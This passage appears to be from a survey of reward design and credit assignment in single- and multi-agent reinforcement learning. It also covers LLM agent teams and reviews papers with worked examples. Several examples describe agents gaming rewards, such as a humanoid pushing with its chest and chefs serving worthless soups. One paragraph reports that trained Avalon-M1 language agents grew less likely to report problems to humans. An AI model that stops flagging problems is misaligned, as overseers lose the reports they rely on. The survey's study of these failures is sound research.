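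### Judging agents from images

A vision-language model can evaluate an agent's behavior in place of a hand-written score. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, which uses such a model to split a task instruction into subtasks and write rewards for them. After the agent has trained, the model looks at images of it, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise it.

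In one test, a humanoid had to push a package to a target with both hands, but it leaned on the package with its chest. The model gave the subtask of placing both hands on the package 0.5, and changed the reward for moving it forward to

reward = forward progress × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

The agent then earned nothing from this term unless both hands were touching the package. Early in the search, the agent was already delivering the package every time, so the success rate alone would have given RDA no basis for changing the reward. Its score for following the instruction was 0.30 at that stage and later rose to 0.68. With Eureka's reward, which led the humanoid to throw the package, the score was 0.28.

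Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but RDA's success rate was slightly lower than Eureka's. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, the difference was small (0.95 against 0.87). However, a second vision-language model produced the scores for following instructions, and it may miss the same things as the first.

Some important facts are also hard to see in a clip. The BIRD raters' judgements of completion had a correlation with the benchmark score of 0.78 on simple arm tasks, 0.36 on tasks such as feeding or scratching a patient, where contact force matters, and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. A vision-language model also rated the clips. Its ratings of high-scoring agents differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Not all of the disagreement is error by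 the judges, because the benchmark score is itself doubtful for the humanoid. But if the model has trouble telling a good agent from a very good one, its ratings become less useful as the search produces better agents.

Giving the judge more than images may help. The BIRD researchers made five changes to RDA, one of which was to give numbers from the simulator to the judge. The new version ranked second of eight programs on the benchmark scores, although it had no access to those scores during its search.

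*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) combines judgements from video with a tree of past experiments. Its example is a four-legged robot that should trot but drags its hind legs, and still earns a high return for moving forward. People preferred the behaviour that ROOT produced in 51% (about chance) to 63% of comparisons with other programs.

### Preferences between imagined episodes

A designer can also ask which of two outcomes is better, without training any agents. In EARS, a method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, two language models first agree on a few quantities that matter. One plays a person with a stake in the outcome, and the other plays a facilitator. The program then generates hypothetical episodes described only by their totals for these quantities, collects preferences between them, and uses those preferences to calculate a weight for each quantity.

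Suppose a policy for a pandemic should limit both days of lockdown and critical cases, and the cost of an episode is

cost = a × days of lockdown + b × critical cases

The first question is whether 60 days and 100 cases are better than 20 days and 300 cases. If the answer is yes, then 60a + 100b is less than 20a + 300b, so a is less than 5b. The second question compares 60 days and 100 cases with 20 days and 180 cases. If the second outcome is better, a is more than 2b. Together, these two answers show that a day of lockdown counts for as much as two to five critical cases. EARS picks each new pair so that the remaining possible weights differ strongly in how they compare the two episodes. The episodes differ in at most two quantities, to make them easier to compare.

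Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a language model to write reward functions for six goals, two each for pandemic policy, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They found that giving the model an extremely detailed description of the goal often led to a reward no closer to the goal than giving it no description. For one of the insulin goals, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how two rewards rank episodes, was 0.16 without a description and 0.21 with a detailed one. The coefficient was 0.84 when a language model read the same detailed description but used it only to choose between imagined episodes.

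So the description probably contained the necessary information, but the language model did not turn it into suitable weights when it wrote the reward directly. Direct prompting worked well when the goal was simple. For example, when the goal was only to move traffic as fast as possible, the detailed description led to a coefficient of 1.00. EARS was usually better on the harder goals, but it did worse than direct prompting on one of the traffic goals.

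In these tests, the preferences came from a known reward function or a language model. It is still unclear whether people can sensibly compare episodes that could never happen.

### Is reward engineering ending?

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) argues that writing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete, especially for teams of agents. People would describe what they want in ordinary language, and language models would write the rewards and revise them as the agents learn. The paper also argues that goals stated in language are inherently closer to what people intend than a list of weights, and easier to check.

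The work of writing and tuning reward code is shrinking. In 2023, Eureka did at least as well as experts on most of its tasks, using a language model that is now far out of date. A LIMEN search costs less than an hour of an engineer's time plus some computing. The human standard is also not very high, since many participants in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards whose best policy was wrong.

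The evidence for the rest of the claim is weaker. Eureka and LIMEN both needed someone to supply a measure of success, and the humanoid results show what can happen when that measure is poor. RDA replaces the measure with a written instruction and a judge, but someone has to write the instruction, and the judge must be able to see whether the agent followed it. EARS needs a person, or a model acting for them, to identify the better outcomes. Su and colleagues concede that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" has many interpretations and that language models can write plausible but unsafe rewards. They propose five experiments to test their position but report no results.

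People can also contribute after seeing what the search produces. Ma, Liang and colleagues had a person comment on how a simulated humanoid ran, and Eureka revised the reward to match the comments. The resulting humanoid was slightly slower but steadier than the one trained on Eureka's highest-scoring reward. When 20 other people compared videos of the two, a large majority preferred the slower one.

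## Several agents: dividing the reward

When several agents work on a common task, the designer has to decide which agents to reward as well as which events. Two specifications can give the same total reward for the same events but train teams that behave very differently, because each agent learns from the share it receives. Working out which agent brought about a result is called credit assignment.

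### Two agents and two sites

Suppose two agents each choose a site to visit. Site X is worth 10 points to the team and site Y is worth 6, and a second visitor to the same site adds nothing. The best possible result is 16, with one agent at each site. If one agent is already at X, the other can receive the following rewards:

| Choice | Value of its own site | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
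| Join the first agent at X | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Go to Y | 6 | 16 | 6 |

If each agent receives the value of its own site, X always gives a higher reward than Y. Both agents go to X, and the team gets 10. Better learning would not help, because each agent already has the highest reward it can get.

A team reward gives every agent the group's result. The second agent then raises its reward from 10 to 16 by going to Y, so splitting up is best.

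A difference reward gives each agent the group's result minus what it would have been without that agent. For agent i and group result G,

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

Joining the first agent at X earns 10 − 10 = 0, and going to Y earns 16 − 10 = 6. The agents again do best by splitting up.

### How the noise grows

With two agents, the team reward works as well as the difference reward. Now suppose there are 100 agents in 50 pairs, each pair with its own X and Y, and the team reward is the total over all pairs. One agent's partner has settled on X, while the other 98 agents still choose at random. If that agent chooses Y instead of X, the total rises by 6 points. But each of the other 49 pairs earns 6, 10 or 16 points by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so their combined points have a standard deviation of about 30 (4.2 × √49).

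The agent therefore has to try each site many times before it can tell which is better. The last column shows how many tries it takes for the 6-point gain to be twice its standard error:

| Agents in the team | Standard deviation due to the other pairs | Tries of each site |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 100 | 30 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 95 | about 2,000 |

The number of tries needed grows in proportion to team size. Paying each agent the average instead of the total doesn't help, because averaging shrinks the gain and the noise equally. With a difference reward, the other pairs appear in both terms and cancel out, so one try of each site is enough for a team of any size.

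*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes the same dilemma in a foraging game. Agents that received only their own rewards could learn faster, especially in large teams, but sometimes settled on behaviour that was poor for the group. Agents that received a team reward cooperated, but noise in that reward could slow their learning.

### Two properties and their cost

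In the 1990s and 2000s, David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer, Adrian Agogino and others studied which private rewards would lead a group of learners to a common goal. They looked for rewards that were factored and had high learnability, terms used in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. A set of rewards is factored if any change of action that raises an agent's own reward also raises the team's result. A reward has high learnability if it depends mainly on the agent's own action.

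The value of an agent's own site depends only on its own action, but it is not factored. A team reward is factored, but in a large group its learnability is low. The difference reward is factored because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in Dᵢ equals the change in G. It is also more learnable, because the subtraction removes much of the other agents' effect. (Like the team reward, it can still let a group settle on a poor equilibrium.)

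The subtracted term is sometimes easy to compute. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* uses a problem in which each agent picks a night of the week to visit a bar that can be too crowded. An agent can compute the term from the attendance on its own night alone, because its absence would not have changed attendance on the other nights.

Usually the term describes something that did not happen, so someone has to simulate or estimate it. Simulating it separately for each of 100 agents takes 100 extra runs for every real one. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that removing an agent is possible in some applications, such as managing air traffic, but may be impossible in general. When an agent can't be removed, designers often compare its action with its average action instead.

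Difference rewards can also look unfair. If both agents go to X, each receives 0 although the team earned 10, because either could have stayed away without reducing the team's reward. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the whole reward by giving each agent the average of what it adds over every order in which the agents could have joined. At X, the first to arrive adds 10 and the second adds 0, so each agent gets 5.

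Dividing the reward fairly can still give agents a bad incentive. Suppose Y is worth only 4. An agent that shares X gets a Shapley value of 5 and would get 4 at Y, so both agents stay at X and the team gets 10 instead of 14. The difference reward is 0 for sharing X and 4 for going to Y, which leads to the better result.

### Who gets the bonus in a shared kitchen

Even with small bonuses for intermediate steps, the designer must decide which agent should receive them. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) studied this in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two chefs make onion soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the chefs. One has the ingredients and the other has the pots, so the first must pass onions across the counter to the second.

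An episode lasts 400 steps. Delivering a soup with three onions earns 20 points, which the chefs split equally. The game's built-in shaping adds 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it is useful and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Each bonus goes to the chef who performs the action, so the supplier gets nothing when the other chef puts its onion in the pot. Urgun and Gungor's manual reward has the same bonuses but splits each equally between the chefs.

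They trained the chefs with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO in which the critic receives information from all agents during training. MAPPO often uses a single team reward, but in their version each chef learned from its own reward, so it mattered which chef received a bonus.

With shared bonuses, the chefs scored 65.6 on average, or about three correct soups per episode. When only the acting chef received the bonuses, the average fell to 0.4, and performance dropped with all five seeds.

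The supplier still received 10 points for every correct soup, so it had an incentive to help. But untrained chefs almost never complete a delivery, and chefs trained on the delivery reward alone scored 0. The supplier therefore had little chance to learn that passing onions eventually earns points.

A second problem was that the cook's bonus for picking up a soup did not depend on whether the soup was correct. A one-onion soup earned the cook 3 + 5 = 8 points. A three-onion soup earned 9 + 5 + 10 = 24 points, where the 10 is half the delivery reward, so it also earned 8 points per onion. A cook with few onions therefore had little reason to wait for three. In 150 test episodes with the built-in shaping, the chefs delivered 407 soups. All were worthless, and 386 contained a single onion.

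### Repairing the kitchen's rewards

Urgun and Gungor also tested whether a language model could find and repair such faults. They compared five ways of producing a reward:

- the task reward alone
- the manual reward
- a search modelled on Eureka
- a language-model agent that can also inspect the code, analyse records and run short training tests
- the same agent with a diagnostic module, which measures the incentives that a reward creates

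In Overcooked, the module replays each recorded situation twice, once with a chef acting and once with the chef standing still, and checks which earns more. This showed that the built-in shaping gave 5 points more for picking up a worthless soup than for doing nothing.

The agent first penalised worthless soups. This removed a bad incentive but gave the supplier no reason to start, and the score in a development run was 0. When the agent also shared the credit for useful ingredient placements and added a small penalty for holding a dish too early, the score rose to 110.7. It reached 128.7 after further changes, including credit to the supplier when the cook collected a correct soup.

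Urgun and Gungor then trained new policies on each final reward with five new seeds. They also used a second kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where each chef has its own ingredients and serving counter, and a foraging game in which two agents must pick up food together. The table shows the mean task score and the standard deviation across seeds:

| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
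|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.70 ± 0.32 |
| Manual, shared in both kitchens | 65.6 ± 32.7 | 194.8 ± 113.0 | 0.66 ± 0.22 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 345.3 ± 25.8 | 0.74 ± 0.33 |
| Agent without the module | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 372.1 ± 33.2 | 0.75 ± 0.21 |
| Agent with the module | 87.2 ± 27.4 | 380.4 ± 37.6 | 0.88 ± 0.07 |

The agent with the module came first in all three tasks, but this ranking is less certain than the effect of sharing credit. In Forced Coordination, it led the manual reward by 21.6 points (95% interval −8.8 to 50.3). With twice as much training, it scored 168.0 and the Eureka-style search scored 163.1. Urgun and Gungor also ran each search only once.

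A further test showed that the division of credit matters a lot, although the scores are noisy. Under the selected reward, putting an onion in the pot gave 4.5 points to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 to the cook instead, leaving the team's total unchanged, and ran both versions with a different set of five seeds. The score fell from about 68 to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The selected reward had scored 87.2 with the earlier seeds, so changing the seeds alone moved the average by 19 points, almost as much as the selected reward's lead over the manual reward. The fall to 0.4 is much larger than that, so it is unlikely to be due to the seeds alone.

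The foraging game had a similar fault, although it involved no transfer of credit. Its manual reward rewarded each agent for approaching the nearest food, even when this took the agent away from the food that both agents could reach soonest. The repaired reward slightly penalised such moves and gave more reward for progress towards the common target.

### Can agents learn their own shaping?

If dividing rewards by hand is difficult, each agent might learn its own shaping. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tested this on a task in which three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Every agent had a small neural network that produced extra rewards from what that agent observed. Akella compared this method with MAPPO and with independent PPO, in which each agent learns separately:

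| Method | Reported reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| Independent PPO | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Independent agents with learned shaping | −24.20 | 0.89 |

Akella concludes that agents need centralised training to coordinate well, and that better shaping cannot make up for its absence. The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. Akella describes the reward as minus the sum of the agents' distances from landmarks and penalties for collisions, so it can never be positive. Yet MAPPO scored 1.92, and some of its runs started at about +19. The reported scores presumably include bonuses, and it is unclear whether they are comparable across methods.

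MAPPO also covered the fewest landmarks. Akella attributes this to sophisticated positioning and calls the other agents short-sighted for heading to the nearest landmark. But the written reward adds up each agent's distance to its nearest landmark, so apart from avoiding collisions, it favours going to the nearest landmark.

The theoretical argument has a gap too. Akella defines each agent's objective as the environment's reward plus learned shaping, but the proof sketch considers only the shaping. If the shaping were zero and the environment gave the agents a team reward, every agent would maximise the team's result, and no agent could gain by leaving the best joint policy.

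Individual rewards can lead to the best result even when neither agent's reward depends on what the other does. In the two-site example, each agent could receive the value of its own site, with 5 extra points for the second agent if it chooses Y. The second agent then gets 11 at Y and 10 at X, so the agents split up and the team gets 16. However, someone has to know which bonus to offer, and agents with only local information may fail to discover it, which makes the problem hard to learn.

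What remains is a modest negative result. On one task, with three seeds, this form of learned shaping did no better than independent PPO.

### Algorithms that estimate credit themselves

Some learning algorithms take a single team reward and compute each agent's credit from it. COMA, published in 2018, trains a critic to estimate the team's return for each combination of actions. COMA then compares the estimate for an agent's chosen action with the average over all the actions that agent could have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed. In the two-site example, suppose one agent is at X and the other chooses each site half the time. The average return is (10 + 16)/2 = 13, so COMA assigns the second agent +3 for going to Y and −3 for joining the first at X.

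With COMA, the designer doesn't have to compute a difference reward, but the method's accuracy depends on the critic. COMA also has to evaluate every alternative action, which is practical only when there are few.

Value factorisation splits the estimated value of a joint action into one part per agent, so that each agent can choose the action that maximises its own part. The simplest version, VDN, adds the parts together. A later version, QMIX, allows any combination in which raising one agent's part never lowers the total.

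These rules can fail even in the two-site example. If the agents have tried all four combinations equally often, the best additive fit is:

| Where the agents go | True team result | Best additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both to X | 10 | 14 |
| One to each site | 16 | 12 |
| Both to Y | 6 | 10 |

Each agent's own part is higher for X, so both go there and the team gets 10. QMIX cannot represent the true results exactly either, because X is the better choice when the other agent is at Y and the worse one when the other is at X. No fixed ranking of an agent's actions is right in both cases. (The estimates change as the agents gather new experience, so a real run need not stay there.)

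Le and Ta propose a compromise between individual and team rewards. Their algorithm counts another agent's reward towards an action only from the moment the action could have affected that agent. For N agents that never affect one another, their bound on the experience needed is N times lower than with a team reward, but it is no lower if every agent immediately affects all the others.

A person can specify which agents affect which others, or the algorithm can estimate this by checking how well one agent's change of state predicts another's action. On six foraging tasks, independent PPO scored 0.66 with individual rewards, 0.68 with a team reward and 0.89 with this method. MAPPO scored 0.58, 0.77 and 0.85 respectively. The version that estimates these effects did not help in a combat game, and it assumes that an agent's own state is enough to tell which others can affect it.

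With all these methods, the designer still has to decide what should count toward the team's result, and none of them can divide credit for a success that never happens. In Forced Coordination, chefs trained on the task reward alone scored 0, so even with these methods the designer would have needed bonuses to get learning started.

### Teams of language models

Companies and researchers now train teams of language models that pass messages to one another, and the same question arises about which message deserves the credit. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counted 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, only six of them on several agents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues that when every part of a long interaction shares one final reward, it becomes hard to distinguish any single decision's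 contribution from noise.

An action here is a whole message, so no algorithm can list all the alternatives as COMA does. But if the record contains everything the agents read, a program can replay a conversation from any point and run the counterfactual instead of estimating it.

One way to divide the reward is to compare the team's score with its score when an agent is removed. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which uses it to answer a mathematics problem. They credited the Thinker with the team's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. In their main comparison, all four models were 1 to 2.2 points more accurate on one standard test than with a shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model dropped from 57.5% to 45%. The method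 also needs extra runs and cannot credit the Solver in the same way, because without a Solver there is no answer to score.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to a planner that hands out subtasks to workers. Its method, SHARP, is named after the Shapley value but computes a difference reward for each worker by masking that worker's contribution. Accuracy on questions that require several steps of reasoning rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, while time per training batch rose from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The test had only 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

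Removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of the particular message it wrote. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure a message's value by replacing it with others that the same agent might have written, letting the team finish each time and comparing the final rewards. With two agents, four continuations per message ranked the alternatives fairly accurately. The correlation with a more extensive reference was 0.69, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. After training with this method, the team solved 82.8% of problems on a mathematics test, compared with 74.5% when both agents received the same score and 69.3% with a critic.

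The method became less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both ranked the opening messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Adding agents does not directly make the estimates noisier, because the noise in each one depends on how many continuations the program runs for that message. But in the ten-agent chain, the opening message made almost no difference to the result, so there was little to rank. A replay is also inexact if the agents have changed something outside the conversation that the program cannot restore.

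However, a plain team reward may be enough. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained up to nine agents together, a chief executive and its specialists, without estimating any agent's contribution. Average performance on 16 tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The paper also cites results from 2020 and 2022 in which PPO agents with only a team reward matched algorithms designed for credit assignment.

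*s³* (2026) likewise gives every action in a team the same credit, and compares each team with other teams working on the same problem. This removes the noise caused by differences in difficulty between problems. In Avalon-M1, all the agents are copies of one model, so experience from every role trains the same network, which may also help average out errors in credit. Zarov and colleagues show that a team reward can work, but they did not test whether it works better than estimating each agent's contribution.

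A team reward also gives agents no credit for behavior the designer did not count. In two of three safety tests, the Avalon-M1 agents became less likely during training to report problems to humans, although they still almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. Zarov and colleagues suspect this was because training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test that explanation.

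Designers can reward useful communication directly, but they then have to define what makes a message useful. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives separate rewards for sharing information, asking for it and answering correctly, and applies them to the relevant parts of each response.

The choice of score also affects what agents learn to report. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, consider a team that submits a list of findings. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to add a claim that has probability q of being true:

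- If the score is the share of true findings that the team reports, adding the claim helps whenever q is above 0.
- If the score is F1, which also falls when the list contains false claims, adding it helps when q is above half the current score. With an F1 of 0.6, the threshold is 30%.
- If a false claim costs as much as a true one earns, the threshold is 50%.

An agent that receives a difference reward would use the same thresholds, because its reward changes by exactly as much as the team's score. If the score does not penalise false claims, the agents will learn to report every guess, even with perfect credit assignment.

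## Several agents: observations, actions and poor joint outcomes

Besides dividing the reward well among a team's agents, the designer has to choose what each agent observes and what it can do. Both choices usually get harder as the team grows. Even with a correct reward, the agents can settle on a poor result.

### More combinations and changing partners

The textbook *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a foraging game in which each agent has six actions: four moves, collecting an item and doing nothing. A program that controls two agents together has 6 × 6 = 36 joint actions in every situation. With three agents it has 216, and with five, 7,776. The number of situations multiplies too. In an example from Panait and Luke's *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, two agents that can each be in 100 states can together be in 10,000.

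The usual way round this is to let each agent learn its own policy from its own observations. Often there is no alternative, because robots in different places may have no reliable link to a central controller. Separate agents can do what a central controller would do if they all observe the full state, because each can work out the same joint action and carry out its own part. But when each observes only part of the state, they may work out different joint actions.

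Separate learners also change one another's environment. In the earlier example of two agents and two sites, site X was worth 10 points to the team, site Y was worth 6, and a second visitor added nothing. The value of each choice depends on what the partner does:

| Chance that the partner goes to X | Average team result from going to X | Average team result from going to Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 6 |
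| 50% | 13 | 11 |
| 62.5% | 12.25 | 12.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 16 |

At first both agents choose at random, so both find X better and start to favour it. Once each goes to X more than 62.5% of the time, Y becomes better for both. What each agent has learned about the sites is then out of date, even though the sites have not changed. The standard convergence proofs for a single learner assume fixed transition probabilities, so they do not cover this case.

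The designer's tests go out of date in the same way. Suppose the designer adds a 7-point bonus for visiting X and tests it with a partner that chooses at random. The agent quickly learns to go to X, which is the better choice with that partner. If the partner later settles on X, the agent still goes there because it gets 17 points with the bonus, against 16 for the alternative, but the team gets 10 instead of 16.

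Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal in simulated football. A team of learning "takers" tried to win the ball from "keepers" that followed a fixed program, and a shaping reward encouraged the takers to spread out. On a 40 by 40 metre pitch, two takers with this reward started better than two without it, but were worse after eight hours of training. With three takers against four keepers, the reward improved the final result. The larger game also had an extra opponent, so the number of takers may not fully explain the difference. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, argue more generally that hand-written rewards for groups are tied to a particular population size and often fail when the agents change, though they do not test this.

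### What a shared critic should observe

As in the cable study, a critic can receive information that the finished agents will not have, and with several agents there is much more of it to choose from. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared four inputs for MAPPO's critic in battles from the game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit:

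| What the critic received | Result |
|---|---|
| All the agents' observations, joined together | Poor, especially with many agents |
| The game's own summary of the battle | Better, but weak in harder battles |
| The summary and the agent's own observations | Strong |
| The same, without duplicated facts | Strong, and better still in several battles |

The first input gets longer with each added agent. The second stays short but leaves out facts about the individual agent, such as which unit it controls and which actions it can take.

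Independent PPO, whose critic receives only the agent's own observations, did about as well as MAPPO in most of the 23 battles. But in a battle of 27 units against 30, its median win rate was 69.5%, compared with 85.9% for MAPPO with the third input and 93.8% with the fourth.

Yu and colleagues also tested Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The table shows average scores:

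| Players | Critic sees what the player sees | Critic also sees the player's own cards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

The critic's extra information made no useful difference with two players but improved results by more than two points with five. A designer who tested the critic only on the two-player game would have left that information out.

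Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) later complicated the advice by proving, in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that a critic that receives only the state can push policies in the wrong direction when the agents have partial views. Suppose a robot has to open whichever of two boxes holds a key, and can look inside them first. The state records where the key is but not whether the robot has looked. A robot that has looked always succeeds, while one that has to guess succeeds half the time. A critic that receives only the state has to give both the same value, for example 0.75 if half of the robots have looked. Because looking does not change the state, it does not raise the critic's estimate, and the robot gets no credit for looking.

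Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the history of the agents' observations and actions. The inputs that worked best in StarCraft were similar, combining a summary of the battle with the agent's own observations. Lyu and colleagues also note that little is hidden from the agents in many popular benchmarks, and on most of those they tried, the type of critic made no significant difference. Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a state-only critic will work in a task where agents have to search for information.

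They also proved that a critic given every agent's history produces, on average, the same policy updates as separate critics, but with more noise. Such a critic may make values easier to learn, but it does not by itself solve coordination problems.

### A correct reward and a poor result

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, show how agents with a correct shared reward can still end up with a poor result. In their climbing game, agents A and B each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the table. The averages show what each action earns when the partner chooses at random:

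| | A's first action | A's second action | A's third action | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B's first action** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **B's second action** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **B's third action** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| **A's average** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best result is 11, but early in training each agent's partner behaves almost randomly, so both agents learn to prefer their third action, which earns them 5. While A keeps choosing its third action, B learns that its second action earns 6. A then learns that its own second action raises the result to 7, and both agents settle on their second actions.

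The agents have reached an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Choosing the first action together is also an equilibrium, and it is worth 4 points more, but an agent that tries it alone gets −30. Occasional experiments don't help much. Suppose each agent tries one of its other two actions 10% of the time, with equal probability. A's first action then earns an average of

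0.9 × (−30) + 0.05 × 11 + 0.05 × 0 = −26.45

so A has every reason to avoid it. If B only ever chose between its first two actions, it would have to choose the first about 77% of the time before A's first action became A's best reply.

In this game the reward is the task metric, so there is no reward gap. The missing 4 points are a learning gap, even though each agent has learned the best reply to the other.

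Claus and Boutilier proved that, under suitable conditions, agents in such games almost certainly reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. Letting the agents observe each other's actions made surprisingly little difference, because they still judged their own actions by what the partner usually did. Changing how the agents explored helped more. In a related game, Claus and Boutilier had agents value an action by the best result it could bring with a cooperative partner, weighted by how likely the partner was to cooperate, and these agents reached the best result every time. Without the weighting, agents did badly because the game had two equally good results and they could not coordinate on one.

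### Shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach

Potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged, and Devlin shows that with several agents it also leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts the returns of all of an agent's policies by the same amount, as it does for a single learner, so the agent's best reply stays the same. This holds however many of the agents receive shaping, provided the potential is zero at the end of each episode.

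But shaping also changes what the agents try first, and therefore which equilibrium they reach. Devlin tested this in a game designed by Boutilier. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 5 points and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks one of two actions. They get 10 points if their choices match and −10 if they differ. If the agents choose at random, the risky route averages 0 points, so the safe route looks better early on.

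Devlin trained pairs of Q-learning agents for 500 episodes, 100 times for each potential:

| What the potential encouraged | Result |
|---|---|
| No shaping | Best result less than 10% of the time |
| Matching choices | Best result much more often |
| Different choices | Better on average than encouraging matching choices |
| The safe route | Always the safe route |

The potential that encouraged different choices also encouraged the agents to take the risky route, where they had more chances to discover that matching was worth 10 points. This explains the third row, which might otherwise look like a mistake. The agents never settled on different choices, because that is not an equilibrium. Even potentials that kept changing at random led to the best result more often than no shaping did.

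The advice to take the safe route sounds the most prudent, yet it ruled out the better result in every run. For a single agent, a bad potential costs time. For a team, it can also lower the final score, however long training continues. The designer therefore has to compare final results over many runs as well as learning speed. (Shaping cannot help in the climbing game itself, because the agents make a single choice and a potential based on states adds the same amount to every action.)

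Hints that are sensible for each agent can also conflict. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained two agents to collect six flags from a set of rooms and then go to a goal. Once both had arrived, each received 100 points for every flag the pair had collected. Each agent observed only its own position and the flags it had picked up. A planning program supplied the potentials, which were higher for later steps of a plan.

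When the program planned for both agents together, it divided the flags between them, and the agents consistently learned to collect all six. When it planned for each agent separately, both plans included all six flags, so the agents got in each other's way at the second flag. Typically one agent stopped following its plan and went straight to the goal while the other collected everything. The pair still got all the flags, but later, so discounting reduced their return. Even so, separate planning worked better than learning without a plan.

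The designers then tried a competitive reward to make the idle agent take part. That agent did start collecting flags, but the pair no longer collected all six. Each agent followed its plan for two or three flags and then left for the goal, because the next flag was often gone. Plans with fewer flags in common worked better, but whoever wrote them had to know both agents' plans.

### Neighbouring traffic junctions

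At a single junction, penalising the queue was a good way to shorten journeys. With two junctions in a row, A can shorten its own queue by sending cars into B's. Suppose A's next green light can release either 12 cars from the main road towards B or 8 cars from a side road that leads out of town. If the road to B is already jammed, the 12 cars only move from one queue to another:

| A's choice | Change in A's queue | Change in B's queue | Total change |
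|---|---|---|---|
| Green for the main road | −12 | +12 | 0 |
| Green for the side road | −8 | 0 | −8 |

An agent rewarded only for shortening A's queue chooses the main road. This is the right choice when the road to B is clear, because the cars can drive straight through and the total falls by 12. The best action therefore depends on whether that road is clear, which a designer working on one junction at a time might not include in the agent's observations.

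If the road is jammed half the time, the average number of cars that leave the queues with each green light is:

| | Reward counts only A's queue | Reward also counts the road to B |
|---|---|---|
| A cannot observe the road to B | 6 | 8 |
| A can observe the road to B | 6 | 10 |

Adding only the sensor does not help, because the reward favours the main road in both cases. Adding only the new reward helps a little, because A learns to choose the side road every time. With both changes, A can respond to the traffic. CoordLight, the network controller mentioned earlier, includes queues on outgoing lanes for the same reason.

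Penalising A for every queue in the city would also give it the right incentive, but most of those queues would only add noise to its reward. During one green light, A can affect only the roads that touch it, so counting the queues on those roads is enough. Over a longer period, a jam at B can spread back through other junctions, so the reward may have to cover more roads.

B's learning also affects which road A should take. If B improves until the road between them is jammed less than a third of the time, an A without the sensor should switch back to the main road. A designer who had tuned A alongside the old B would then have to retrain A.

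The same conflict between individual and group interests arises when agents share a resource. In the Harvest game, agents pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. Each agent gains by picking an apple now, but if all of them do, few apples grow back. Caftory and colleagues used comparisons between whole episodes to train one network to predict rewards. A program made the comparisons using a chosen group measure, such as equality or how late in the episode agents were still finding apples. Each agent then learned from the predicted rewards, using only its own observations. The agents' behaviour matched the chosen measures more closely than it did with standard rewards, and they learned to hold back when apples were scarce. With this method, the designer doesn't have to write a reward for each step, but someone still has to choose the group measure. The experiment covered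 only one game.

### When several agents make the design easier

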